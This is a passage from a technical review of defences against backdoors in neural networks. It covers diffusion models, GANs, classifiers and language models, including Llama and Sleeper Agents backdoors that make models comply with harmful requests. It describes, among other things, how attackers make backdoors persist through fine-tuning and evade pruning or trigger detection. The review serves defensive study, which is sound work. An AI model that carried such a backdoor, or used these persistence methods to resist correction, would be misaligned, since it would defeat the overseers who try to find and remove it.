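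Their most encouraging result was with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, then continued training on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. However, many defenders won't have 100,000 suitable examples.

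Far fewer examples may be enough if they concern the target behaviour. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. None of the examples contained the trigger, so a defender wouldn't need to find it, but would need a good idea of the target behaviour to write the examples.

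What a backdoor makes a model do may also affect whether it survives ordinary fine-tuning. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned language models during pretraining and then trained them to be assistants. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived, while those that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. One plausible reason is that safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, which directly opposes the second kind of backdoor. Ordinary training examples contain coherent answers, but their prompts don't resemble the ones that trigger gibberish.

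### Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

In the experiments above, the attacker made no special effort to resist later training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compare ordinary backdoors with one designed to survive it. They planted backdoors in three small language models, targeting a task in which the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. This favours the defender, who in practice may not know which task the attacker chose.

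| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | LLaMA3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Trigger optimised to persist | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

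The table shows the ASR before and after clean fine-tuning. Fine-tuning almost removed the simplest backdoor from two of the three models but did not affect the persistent one in any of them. The persistent backdoor still had an ASR of 99% to 100% after further training on mathematics and programming, with some clean film reviews mixed in. The direct edits produced a backdoor that was initially weaker, but fine-tuning hardly changed it in two of the models, which fits the difficulty that Chen and colleagues describe.

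An attacker can make a backdoor persist by choosing a trigger for which the backdoor and clean gradients point in similar directions. Cui and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.60 for the persistent trigger and 0.20 for the simple one. They argue that clean training therefore reinforces the persistent backdoor and suppresses the simple one.

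The explanation is incomplete. A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so by the formula given earlier, clean training should slightly strengthen the simple backdoor, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. The researchers measured gradients only at the model's last layer, which may account for the discrepancy. The ASR figures don't depend on the explanation, but they come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

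*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes PERSISTBD, an attack on software-engineering agents that makes an existing backdoor more persistent by adjusting it to be more compatible with later training. A defender who tests clean fine-tuning on a simple practice backdoor could therefore see that backdoor disappear and become too confident that the method will remove the real one. Other attackers could take the same approach with more capable systems.

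### Why the results differ

The attack success rate after clean fine-tuning ranges from nearly 100% in the diffusion experiment to nearly zero in the Llama experiment. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause, but several factors probably contribute.

**Learning rate.** A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step. Souly and colleagues found that increasing it sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% from 90 to 20. A higher rate may also make a model forget a backdoor faster, but the experiment didn't measure forgetting.

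**Amount and type of data.** An and colleagues used a few thousand images, while the Llama test used 100,000 examples. The German experiments suggest that the data's relevance to the target can matter more than its quantity, although they used different models from the Llama test.

Evidence conflicts on whether backdoors are more persistent in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* that they were. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the simple backdoor disappeared from the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but still worked on 70% of triggered inputs in the one with 0.5 billion. Their comparison is weak evidence about size, because the backdoor initially worked on only 46% of triggered inputs in the larger model, and the triggers had different lengths. The models in *Sleeper Agents* were also much larger than these, and some of their safety training used reinforcement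 learning.

**Full or adapter training.** Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Chen and colleagues give the formula for a weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

LoRA trains only two narrow matrices, B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, it trains 65,536 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million.

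If the backdoor is in the frozen weights W₀, LoRA leaves it in place and weight decay doesn't shrink it. The adapter can only learn an addition that counteracts it. This can work, since Souly and colleagues used LoRA when they brought the attack success rate on Pythia close to zero. But removing the adapter later restores the backdoor.

The attacker may have used an adapter too. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a method like LoRA. If so, their GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor was stored in relatively few weights, which might help explain why so few examples were enough to weaken it. A defender who receives such an adapter as a separate file can delete it and go back to the base model.

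### What stronger fine-tuning does to normal output

Clean fine-tuning can be harmless when the data match the model's task. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it cut the simple backdoor's attack success rate from 87% to 4% and raised accuracy on film reviews from 91.73% to 93.96%. For the other two models, accuracy rose by less than half a point. These figures cover only the task used for fine-tuning, so performance on other tasks could have fallen.

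The persistent backdoor was harder to weaken without such damage. After the cleanup, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and its accuracy on film reviews was 94.30%. Cui and colleagues then trained it on mathematics and programming in three ways.

| Further training on mathematics and programming | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
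| All weights | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with clean film reviews mixed in | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

Only the first method weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on film reviews by more than 13 points, so the model was forgetting the task along with the backdoor. Mixing in clean film reviews to protect normal performance left the attack success rate at 100%. Freezing some of the weights preserved both film-review accuracy and the backdoor, and it left the model almost unable to write working programs.

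Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also damage general abilities. Souly and colleagues trained the original Llama model on 1,000 clean examples and compared it with the untouched version on 100 questions from each test.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning without poison |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, school science questions | 95% correct | 50% correct |
| ARC Challenge, harder science questions | 84% correct | 41% correct |
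| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76% correct | 58% correct |
| XSTest, harmless requests that look harmful | 6% refused | 29% refused |

The number of correct answers dropped partly because the training data contained only free-form answers, so the model had trouble replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Souly and colleagues suspect that a better selection of harmless examples would prevent the loss. The model in this test never had a backdoor, and it saw far fewer examples than the 100,000 that brought the ASR close to zero, so the scores don't measure how much that removal would harm normal output. The drop is still a reason for a defender to test abilities outside the fine-tuning data before putting the model back into use.

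## What can retraining do once the trigger is known or reconstructed?

Retraining on clean data can leave a backdoor in place because clean examples never activate the units the backdoor depends on. A defender who knows the trigger can add it to training examples and pair them with normal output. The trigger activates those units, so their gradients are no longer zero, and the loss stays high as long as the model produces the backdoor's target output.

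The normal output is easy to get, because the suspect model produces it whenever the trigger is absent. Let f* be a frozen copy of the suspect model, f the copy under repair, x an ordinary input and τ(x) the same input with the trigger added. The defender trains f to reduce

d(f(τ(x)), f*(x)) + d(f(x), f*(x))

where d is some measure of difference. The two terms correspond to the two conditions for successful removal, one for triggered inputs and one for ordinary inputs. Several of the methods below are versions of this formula, and they differ mainly in how the defender gets the trigger.

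### Reconstructing a trigger from a diffusion model

Trigger inversion means using an optimiser to search for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. In *Elijah*, An and colleagues base the search on a side effect of the attacks. Triggered noise is centred on the trigger instead of zero, and the model has to carry that shift through the denoising steps to arrive at the target. At the first step, the network's average output on triggered noise should therefore be roughly a multiple of the trigger. The search looks for a pattern τ with this property by minimising

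‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Here M is the noise-predicting network, T is the first denoising step (the numbering counts down), ε is ordinary noise, E is the average over many draws of ε, and λ is the fraction of the trigger that appears in the output. An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 because it gave the best detection on a subset of their models among the values they tried between 0 and 1. The search needs the weights but no images or knowledge of the target.

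A pattern of all zeros also gives a loss near zero, because the network's average output on ordinary noise is about zero. Depending on where it starts, the search can therefore end at a pattern that isn't a trigger. An and colleagues start from random values between 0 and 1. The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger, because a repair only needs one that activates the same behaviour.

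### The three losses in Elijah

Once they have a pattern, An and colleagues retrain the model. The simplest loss would be the difference between its outputs on triggered and ordinary noise, ‖M(ε + τ) − M(ε)‖. But the model could reduce this by changing its ordinary output to match the triggered output, which would spread the backdoor to normal use. They prevent this by using a frozen copy of the suspect model, M_f, as a fixed target:

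Loss 1 = E‖M(ε + τ) − M_f(ε)‖

The same weights handle triggered and ordinary noise, so correcting one can disturb the other. A second loss holds the ordinary output in place:

Loss 2 = E‖M(ε) − M_f(ε)‖

An and colleagues don't report a repair with Loss 2 left out, so its separate contribution is unknown.

In a test on one model, these two losses disabled the attacker's trigger within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues searched the repaired model again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target. The losses penalise only the pattern from the first search, so they can leave others working. Training for longer might disable more of them, but An and colleagues expected it to damage normal output.

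They therefore added a third loss, the ordinary diffusion loss on clean images. On its own, this is clean fine-tuning, which left the attack success rate (ASR) close to 1. Combined with the other two, it lets the repair run for longer without losing as much image quality. An and colleagues don't report a second search on the models they repaired with all three losses, so it is less clear whether the combination also closes the remaining routes, and a defender using the method should run that search.

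The clean images can come from the suspect model itself. An and colleagues compared retraining on 10% of the real training data with retraining on the same number of generated images, using models with three combinations of trigger and target. The attack success rate curves overlapped, and image quality changed similarly.

### Results on 296 backdoored models

The main test used backdoors from the BadDiff, TrojDiff and VillanDiff attacks. The table gives changes relative to the backdoored model, so an ASR change of −100% means the trigger no longer worked at all, and a positive FID change means the images got worse.

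| Attack | Model and data | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiff | Standard diffusion, CIFAR10 | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiff | Standard diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | Standard diffusion, CIFAR10 | −100% | +4% |
| TrojDiff | Faster DDIM sampler, CIFAR10 | −100% | +3% |
| VillanDiff | Score-based model, CIFAR10 | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiff | Latent diffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −31% |
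| VillanDiff | Eleven fast samplers, CIFAR10 | −100% | +17% |
| Average | | −99% | +3% |

The average increase in FID looks small mainly because FID fell by 31% for the latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image. Without those models the average increase is 8.5%, and for two of the fast samplers FID rose by 25%. An and colleagues suggest that the score-based and fast-sampler models are more sensitive to training on small datasets. They calculated each FID from only 2,048 images because generating them is slow, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

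The repair also worked over a wide range of attack settings. It reduced the ASR to zero for square triggers 3 to 9 pixels wide, raising FID by at most 11%, and for models with 5% to 90% of their training data poisoned, raising FID by at most 20%.

### Following the trigger over more steps

Elijah examines only the first denoising step. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, extend the search to later steps, which requires a value of λ for each one. For BadDiff they derive

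λ_t = (1 − √α_t) √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

where α_t is set by the noise schedule, the list of how much noise the model handles at each step, and ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step t. In their models α is 0.98 at the first denoising step and ᾱ is almost zero. The formula then gives 0.01005 / 0.02, or about 0.50, which explains why Elijah's value worked. By the last step λ has fallen to about 0.005, so the early steps carry most of the information about the trigger.

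The formula for λ doesn't include the trigger, so a defender who can't calculate λ can plant a backdoor with their own trigger in a copy of the model, measure λ at each step, and use those values to search for the unknown trigger.

Truong and Le tested ten combinations of trigger and target on CIFAR10 models. On average, Elijah's reconstructed triggers produced the target 50% of the time. Those from *PureDiffusion* did so 89% of the time, the same as the attacker's own triggers. Yet most of the *PureDiffusion* triggers were only slightly closer to the real ones than Elijah's were, and one was further away. A reconstruction can evidently work as well as the original without looking much like it. The success rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that each trigger was tested on only 16 images, so individual results are rough.

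Truong and Le's (2025) follow-up, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, adds a second stage to the search. A real trigger should lead the model towards the same picture whatever noise it starts from, so the second stage refines the pattern to make denoising more consistent across noise samples. In their tests, the first stage was better at finding patterns that work, and the second brought them closer to the attacker's trigger. The search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

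### How often does Elijah miss the backdoor?

An and colleagues report detection accuracy of 98% to 100% for every group of models in their table. Two other groups had much less success with the same method. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) say in *Diff-Cleanse* that it failed to identify backdoors effectively in their experiments. Truong and Le (2025) give figures from tests on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

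| Attack | Elijah, standard triggers | Elijah, harder triggers | PureDiffusion, standard triggers | PureDiffusion, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiff | 89% | 25% | 100% | 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% | 16% | 100% | 98% |
| VillanDiff | 12% | 8% | 100% | 76% |

The standard triggers are those supplied with the attacks, such as a grey box or a small stop sign. The harder ones include a larger stop sign and warning signs. Elijah wrongly flagged 53% of the clean models as backdoored in the BadDiff test with standard triggers.

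Truong and Le attribute Elijah's poor results to its reliance on a single denoising step. That could explain the results on harder triggers, but An and colleagues detected nearly all the triggers they used, which were similar to the standard ones. The detector learns from example models what counts as suspicious, so different examples might explain some of the difference in results, although neither paper tests this. Both groups that found Elijah weak were presenting a competing method, so a test by someone without one would be useful.

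A reconstructed trigger that works only some of the time may be enough to repair a model. When the trigger was a small stop sign and the target a picture of a hat, Elijah's reconstruction produced the target 50% of the time in Truong and Le's first paper and 28% in their second. Yet An and colleagues had successfully repaired a model with what appears to be the same trigger and target. A reconstruction that never works, as in the test with the larger stop sign, is probably not enough. Truong and Le stop at detection in both papers, so nobody has yet shown how much their better triggers would improve removal.

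Jiang and colleagues also point out that Elijah handles only backdoors whose target is a single image, because its detector checks for outputs that are nearly identical pixel by pixel. TrojDiff can target a whole class of images, such as horses, or handwritten sevens in a model that normally generates photographs. Images within such a class vary too much for Elijah's detector to catch the backdoor.

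Their own search compares what the images contain. It uses an image encoder, a network that represents similar pictures by similar vectors, and looks for a pattern that makes the images' vectors as alike as possible. They found that clean diffusion models have such patterns too, though the resulting images usually make no sense to a person. To avoid these false triggers, the search rejects images that are almost blank or close to random noise. It then flags the model if the pattern makes at least half of the outputs very similar. The search was nearly 100% accurate on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. They remove the backdoor by pruning instead of retraining.

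Attackers can also design backdoors to resist inversion. An and colleagues tried two attacks that took their method into account, and in both cases the backdoor failed. Truong and Le tested two attacks meant to evade their detector, one aimed at each half of it. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the targeted halves to 66% and 47%, but the two halves together still classified about 98% of models correctly. The defenders devised all these attacks themselves, so the results are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, and a search that finds no trigger doesn't prove that a model is clean.

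### Text triggers in image models

In text-to-image models, the trigger can be in the prompt as well as in the noise. Searching the noise won't find a trigger word, and a gradient search is harder with words because they don't vary continuously. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, assume that the defender already knows the trigger phrase. Their method, SKD-CAG, uses the suspect model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the clean prompt, the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added, and training makes the student's predicted noise match the teacher's.

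It also compares their cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word in the prompt influences each part of the picture. The combined loss is

L = (1 − a) L_pred + a L_attn

where L_pred is the mean squared difference between the predicted noise, L_attn is the same for the attention maps, and a sets the balance. The best value in their tests was 0.5. With a = 1, which ignores the predicted noise, the method removed nothing.

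The teacher has no attention map for the trigger words because they aren't in its prompt, so the defender has to choose one for the student to imitate. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried random noise, which scatters the trigger's influence over the picture; a black image, which suppresses it; and the map of a random word put in the trigger's place.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model with about a billion parameters, using two backdoors. One adds a patch to the top-left corner of the image, and the other turns the whole image black and white. People counted how many of the images from 100 triggered prompts were free of the backdoor's effect. CLIP-IQA is an automatic score for image quality, and higher is better.

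| Method | Patch removed | Quality | Black-and-white style removed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | n/a | 0.650 | n/a | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning reversal | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Matching predicted noise only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
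| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

The paper's headline figures of 100% and 93% come from two different versions of SKD-CAG. A defender would have to choose a version before knowing how well it works, and the black-image version looks safer.

Fine-tuning reversal trains the model on triggered prompts paired with the original images. It goes further than clean fine-tuning because the training prompts contain the trigger, but most defenders won't have the original images. On the patch backdoor, it came within three images of the best result, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 prompts. The gap on the black-and-white backdoor was larger, at 12 points.

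Matching the predicted noise alone did as well as fine-tuning reversal on the patch and better on the style. The attention maps seem to make the repair more precise. With them, the repaired model's pictures stayed close to the original model's instead of differing noticeably.

Concept erasure trains a model to stop producing something, such as an artist's style. It steers the output away from whatever the chosen words normally produce, but gives the model no correct image to train towards. Used against the patch, it blurred the whole image and usually left the patch in place. With longer training, removal fell from 20% after 400 epochs to 13% after 600.

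An incomplete reconstruction of the trigger may be enough. In the patch test, the trigger was "New Trigger". Training with only "New" removed 99% of the patches, and training with only "Trigger" removed 95%. However, the test used a single two-word phrase, and each half is part of the real trigger.

### Repairing from one suspicious prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single prompt that has set off the backdoor, without trying to identify the trigger. The method therefore can't work until someone has used the trigger. To find such a prompt, it measures how much the predicted noise changes from each denoising step to the next. A trigger tends to cause a jump at particular steps, which the method detects by comparison with 500 clean prompts. Across five attacks, the test classified 86% of prompts correctly, with a range of 74% to 96%.

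The repair then goes as follows:

1. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt. It adds scenes or objects around the original text but keeps that text intact, so the trigger is still in there somewhere.
2. For each version, the suspect model and a reference model both generate an image. The reference model doesn't have to be clean in general, as long as it behaves normally on this prompt.
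3. The defender adds noise to both images and trains the suspect model to denoise the reference image correctly, which teaches it the normal response to the triggered prompt.
4. A second loss makes its noise predictions for the two images less alike, to disrupt the path that leads to the target.

Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the jumps occurred, either the first 20% of the steps or the first 60%. It takes about three minutes on one data-centre GPU. Averaged over four attacks, the ASR fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. With step 3 alone, it fell only to 39.2%, so the disruption contributes much of the reduction. Spreading the same amount of training over all the denoising steps left the ASR at 29.7%.

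Quality on clean prompts fell for three of the four attacks, with FID rising from 36.28 to 44.36 in the worst case. The average FID barely changed, from 42.89 to 42.40, because it dropped sharply for the fourth attack. These scores compare the repaired model's images with a clean model's output instead of real photographs, so they measure how far the repaired model is from that clean model.

The reference image is most useful when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. In one attack, "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Simply erasing the phrase stops the model from producing the zebra, but may also leave it unable to draw a beautiful dog. To prevent this, Wang, Gu and colleagues give the model a picture of a dog to learn from. A defender who has the reference model could use it instead, so the repair makes sense mainly when the suspect model has been fine-tuned to do something the reference model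 can't.

### Overwriting the trigger in a language model

In a language model, a defender who knows the trigger can overwrite the backdoor by training on triggered prompts with normal answers. The answers can come from the suspect model itself. For each ordinary prompt x, the defender records the model's answer y, inserts the trigger to get τ(x), and trains the model to reduce

−log p(y | τ(x)) − log p(y | x)

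Once the trigger is known or reconstructed, retraining can make the model more likely to give a normal answer when the trigger is present, while preserving its normal answers when the trigger is absent. If the backdoor makes a coding model delete files whenever a prompt contains "Please", the new examples would pair requests containing "Please" with harmless code.

Overwriting may work only for the triggers in the training examples, so the defender should vary the trigger's wording and position and keep some variants back for testing. Training on approximate triggers can even make the backdoor harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely and still misbehaved when it appeared, so a defender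 who tested only the approximate triggers would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

Recovering the exact trigger is therefore valuable, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do it. Language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can be prompted to repeat parts of them. The researchers prompt the model with the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. They collect what it writes, pick out fragments that keep recurring and test them as possible triggers. A real trigger produces signs inside the model, including attention heads that concentrate on it and largely ignore the rest of the prompt.

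To use this method, the defender needs access to the model's internals but doesn't have to train anything or know the target in advance. The method recovered working triggers from a range of models. It is less suited to backdoors with open-ended targets, such as insecure code that differs every time, because there is no fixed output to look for. It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text, which an attacker could try to prevent.

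### Training against a simulated trigger

If the defender can't recover the trigger, training can substitute a change to the network's internal vectors. A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through many layers, so any trigger has to act by changing them. Changes to the vectors can be arbitrarily small, so an optimiser can search for harmful ones by gradient descent, which is much harder with words.

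BEEAR, a method Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, alternates between two steps. It first searches for one small change to the vectors in a chosen layer that makes the model behave badly on many different prompts. It then trains the model to behave well with that change in place, and includes ordinary examples in the training to keep the model useful. The steps are repeated so that the search finds new changes once the model has learned to resist the old ones. Zeng and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of backdoors planted during safety training from over 95% to below 1%.

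The defender has to supply examples of the bad behaviour and of the correct response. This is feasible when the backdoor makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, since a list of such requests is easy to write. It is much harder when the target behaviour could be anything, because the search covers only behaviour the defender has thought of.

CROW, which Min and colleagues introduced later in 2024, doesn't require this. It relies on the observation that a clean model's vectors change fairly smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. If h_l is the vector after layer l, the method measures the abruptness as the average over layers of

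1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1})

where cos is the cosine similarity. For each clean training example, CROW alters the input vectors slightly in the direction that makes this quantity larger, imitating a trigger. It then trains the model to keep the layers consistent despite the alteration, along with the usual loss on clean text. A small set of clean examples is enough, and the defender needs neither the trigger nor the target. The researchers found large reductions in ASR for backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused refusals or inserted code.

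Both methods can fail if the simulated trigger doesn't match the real one closely enough. BEEAR searches for small changes to the activations in one layer, and CROW assumes that the backdoor disrupts the normally smooth change in activations from layer to layer. A backdoor that works differently could survive, and the defender cannot check directly without the real trigger.

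## Can the backdoor be pruned away?

Pruning removes parts of a network, from single weights to whole units or channels. (A channel is one of a convolutional layer's feature maps, together with the filter that computes it.) Developers mostly prune networks to make them smaller and faster, but pruning can also delete units that only a backdoor's trigger activates. Fine-tuning on clean data leaves these units alone because clean data doesn't activate them.

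Pruning is difficult because the defender must decide what to delete, removing enough to eliminate the backdoor but not so much that it damages normal output. The methods below differ mainly in how they rank candidates for deletion.

### Removing what clean inputs don't use

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, rank units by how active they are on clean inputs. They designed the method for classifiers:

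1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the units one by one, starting with the least active.
3. Measure accuracy on clean held-out data after each removal, and stop when it falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The pruning steps rely on the backdoor being in units that normal inputs don't use. Liu and colleagues checked this on three backdoored classifiers. A face-recognition network identifies the wearer of a particular pair of sunglasses as someone else. A spoken-digit recogniser reports the next digit up when the audio contains a noise pattern. A traffic-sign detector misclassifies a sign that has a Post-it note on it.

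The assumption held for all three. Pruning the first units affected neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. The next units pruned were used only by the backdoor, and the ones after that were necessary for classifying clean inputs. The backdoors failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been pruned, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. By then, pruning alone had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

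### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own pruning step. The attacker prunes the least active units from a clean network, trains the backdoor into the remaining units, and then restores the pruned ones with lower biases so that they stay inactive on clean inputs. A defender who starts by pruning the least active units removes these decoys and leaves the backdoor, which is in units that also produce normal behaviour.

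Pruning alone did badly against this attack. In the face network, the attack success rate fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

A backdoor that shares units with normal behaviour is more vulnerable to fine-tuning than one that uses separate units, because clean data produce gradients for the shared units. The method therefore combines pruning with fine-tuning. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) under each defence.

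| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

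Combining pruning with fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could choose weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss that still contains the backdoor, so that fine-tuning settles there. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would destroy the backdoor, because that would amount to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed. The persistent language-model backdoors that Cui and colleagues built in 2025 suggest that attackers can find such weights, at least in small models.

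### Ranking units by sensitivity

Low activity is only a rough sign that a unit belongs to a backdoor. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for a more specific sign. They multiply each unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and use an optimiser to search for the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that most increase the loss on clean images.

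In a backdoored classifier, these small changes cause many clean images to be classified as the attacker's target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to the changes activating units that are normally dormant on clean inputs. The same changes cause fewer errors in a benign network, and those errors don't favour the attacker's class.

To decide which units to prune, the method gives each one a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then chooses all the masks m together to minimise

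α L(m) + (1 − α) max L(m + δ, ξ)

L is the loss on clean data, the maximum is over the allowed values of δ and ξ, and α sets the balance between normal accuracy and resistance to the changes. The method then zeroes the weights of any unit whose mask falls below a threshold. ResNet-18, the image classifier used in the tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 units, so the method has few values to fit and can work with very little data.

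Wu and Wang compared it with other defences on CIFAR10, giving each only 500 clean images. The averages below cover six backdoor attacks.

| Defence | Average ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | n/a |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

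Fine-pruning did worse here than in its original tests. The attack success rate after fine-pruning ranged from 0.3% to 65%, and was highest for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. Fine-tuning alone removed more of the backdoor on average, but reduced accuracy more.

Adversarial neuron pruning doesn't carry over directly to generators. The search for sensitive neurons needs only a loss, so a defender could try it with a diffusion model's denoising loss. But the evidence that sensitive neurons belong to the backdoor comes from classifiers, where the defender can see images move into one class. A generator has no such class, and its sensitive neurons might be the ones that matter most for image quality.

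### Pruning a GAN

Rawat and colleagues adapted the pruning step of fine-pruning to their MNIST generators. They had no validation images, so they ran 10,000 ordinary noise vectors through the networks. They ranked the units by the absolute value of their activation, because the generators use Leaky ReLU, whose negative outputs also carry information. They pruned the output of the first dense layer, which turns the noise vector into the features that later layers use to build the picture.

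With half of these activations removed, the four attacks gave three different outcomes:

- The ReX generator produced a digit on the trigger.
- The TrAIL and ReD generators produced a distorted version of the target, but not a digit.
- The BAAAN generator's output on the trigger was largely unchanged.

Rawat and colleagues consider all of these except BAAAN adequately defended, because the target was distorted and normal output changed little. Only the ReX repair met the stricter definition, under which a sanitised model should respond to the trigger as if it were absent.

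Pruning's success against ReX fits how the attack works. ReX puts the backdoor in added units and, in these experiments, doubles the size of the layers it expands, so half of the units in each expanded layer are the attacker's. These should contribute almost nothing to ordinary pictures. If they are also the least active, pruning half of the layer would leave something close to the original generator. Rawat and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that the ReX model is larger and that the attack makes its weights sparser. In the MNIST model, a defender might not need to rank the units, because they could see the blocks of zeros between the original and added weights. The ReX attack on StyleGAN left no such pattern.

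BAAAN is harder to explain. Rawat and colleagues suggest that its generator may have been over-parameterised, with more capacity than its task required, so half of a layer could be pruned without affecting the backdoor. That may be true, but the TrAIL and ReD generators had the same basic design and their backdoors did not survive intact. BAAAN's second discriminator might spread the backdoor over more of the layer or put it in units that are also active on ordinary noise, but the experiment doesn't test either possibility.

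Fine-pruning's stopping rule also can't be used, because it depends on accuracy, which a generator doesn't have. A defender can instead limit the expected distortion between the pruned and unpruned generators, but that doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. To check that, Rawat and colleagues relied on knowing the trigger and the target.

### Removing the channels that respond to a trigger

The alternative is to look for the units that a trigger activates. Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues, does this for diffusion models. It first reconstructs a trigger by inversion, then uses the reconstruction to find the channels to prune.

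The method estimates how important each channel is, once on ordinary noisy images and once on noisy images with the reconstructed trigger added. For a channel i with weights θ_ik, the importance is

I_i = Σ_k | θ_ik · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_ik |

L_t is the error in the model's noise prediction at step t. Each product of a weight and its gradient approximates how much the error would change if that weight were zero, so the sum estimates the effect of removing the whole channel. Jiang and colleagues subtract the score on ordinary images from the score on triggered ones. A large difference means the channel matters for the backdoor but not much for normal output.

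They add up the gradients over only the noisiest 50 of the 1,000 steps, which saves time. Including more steps made little difference, so the same channels seem to respond to the trigger throughout the process.

They then remove the highest-ranking 1% to 2% of channels in each layer and fine-tune the pruned model θ′ with the loss

‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(x_t) − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

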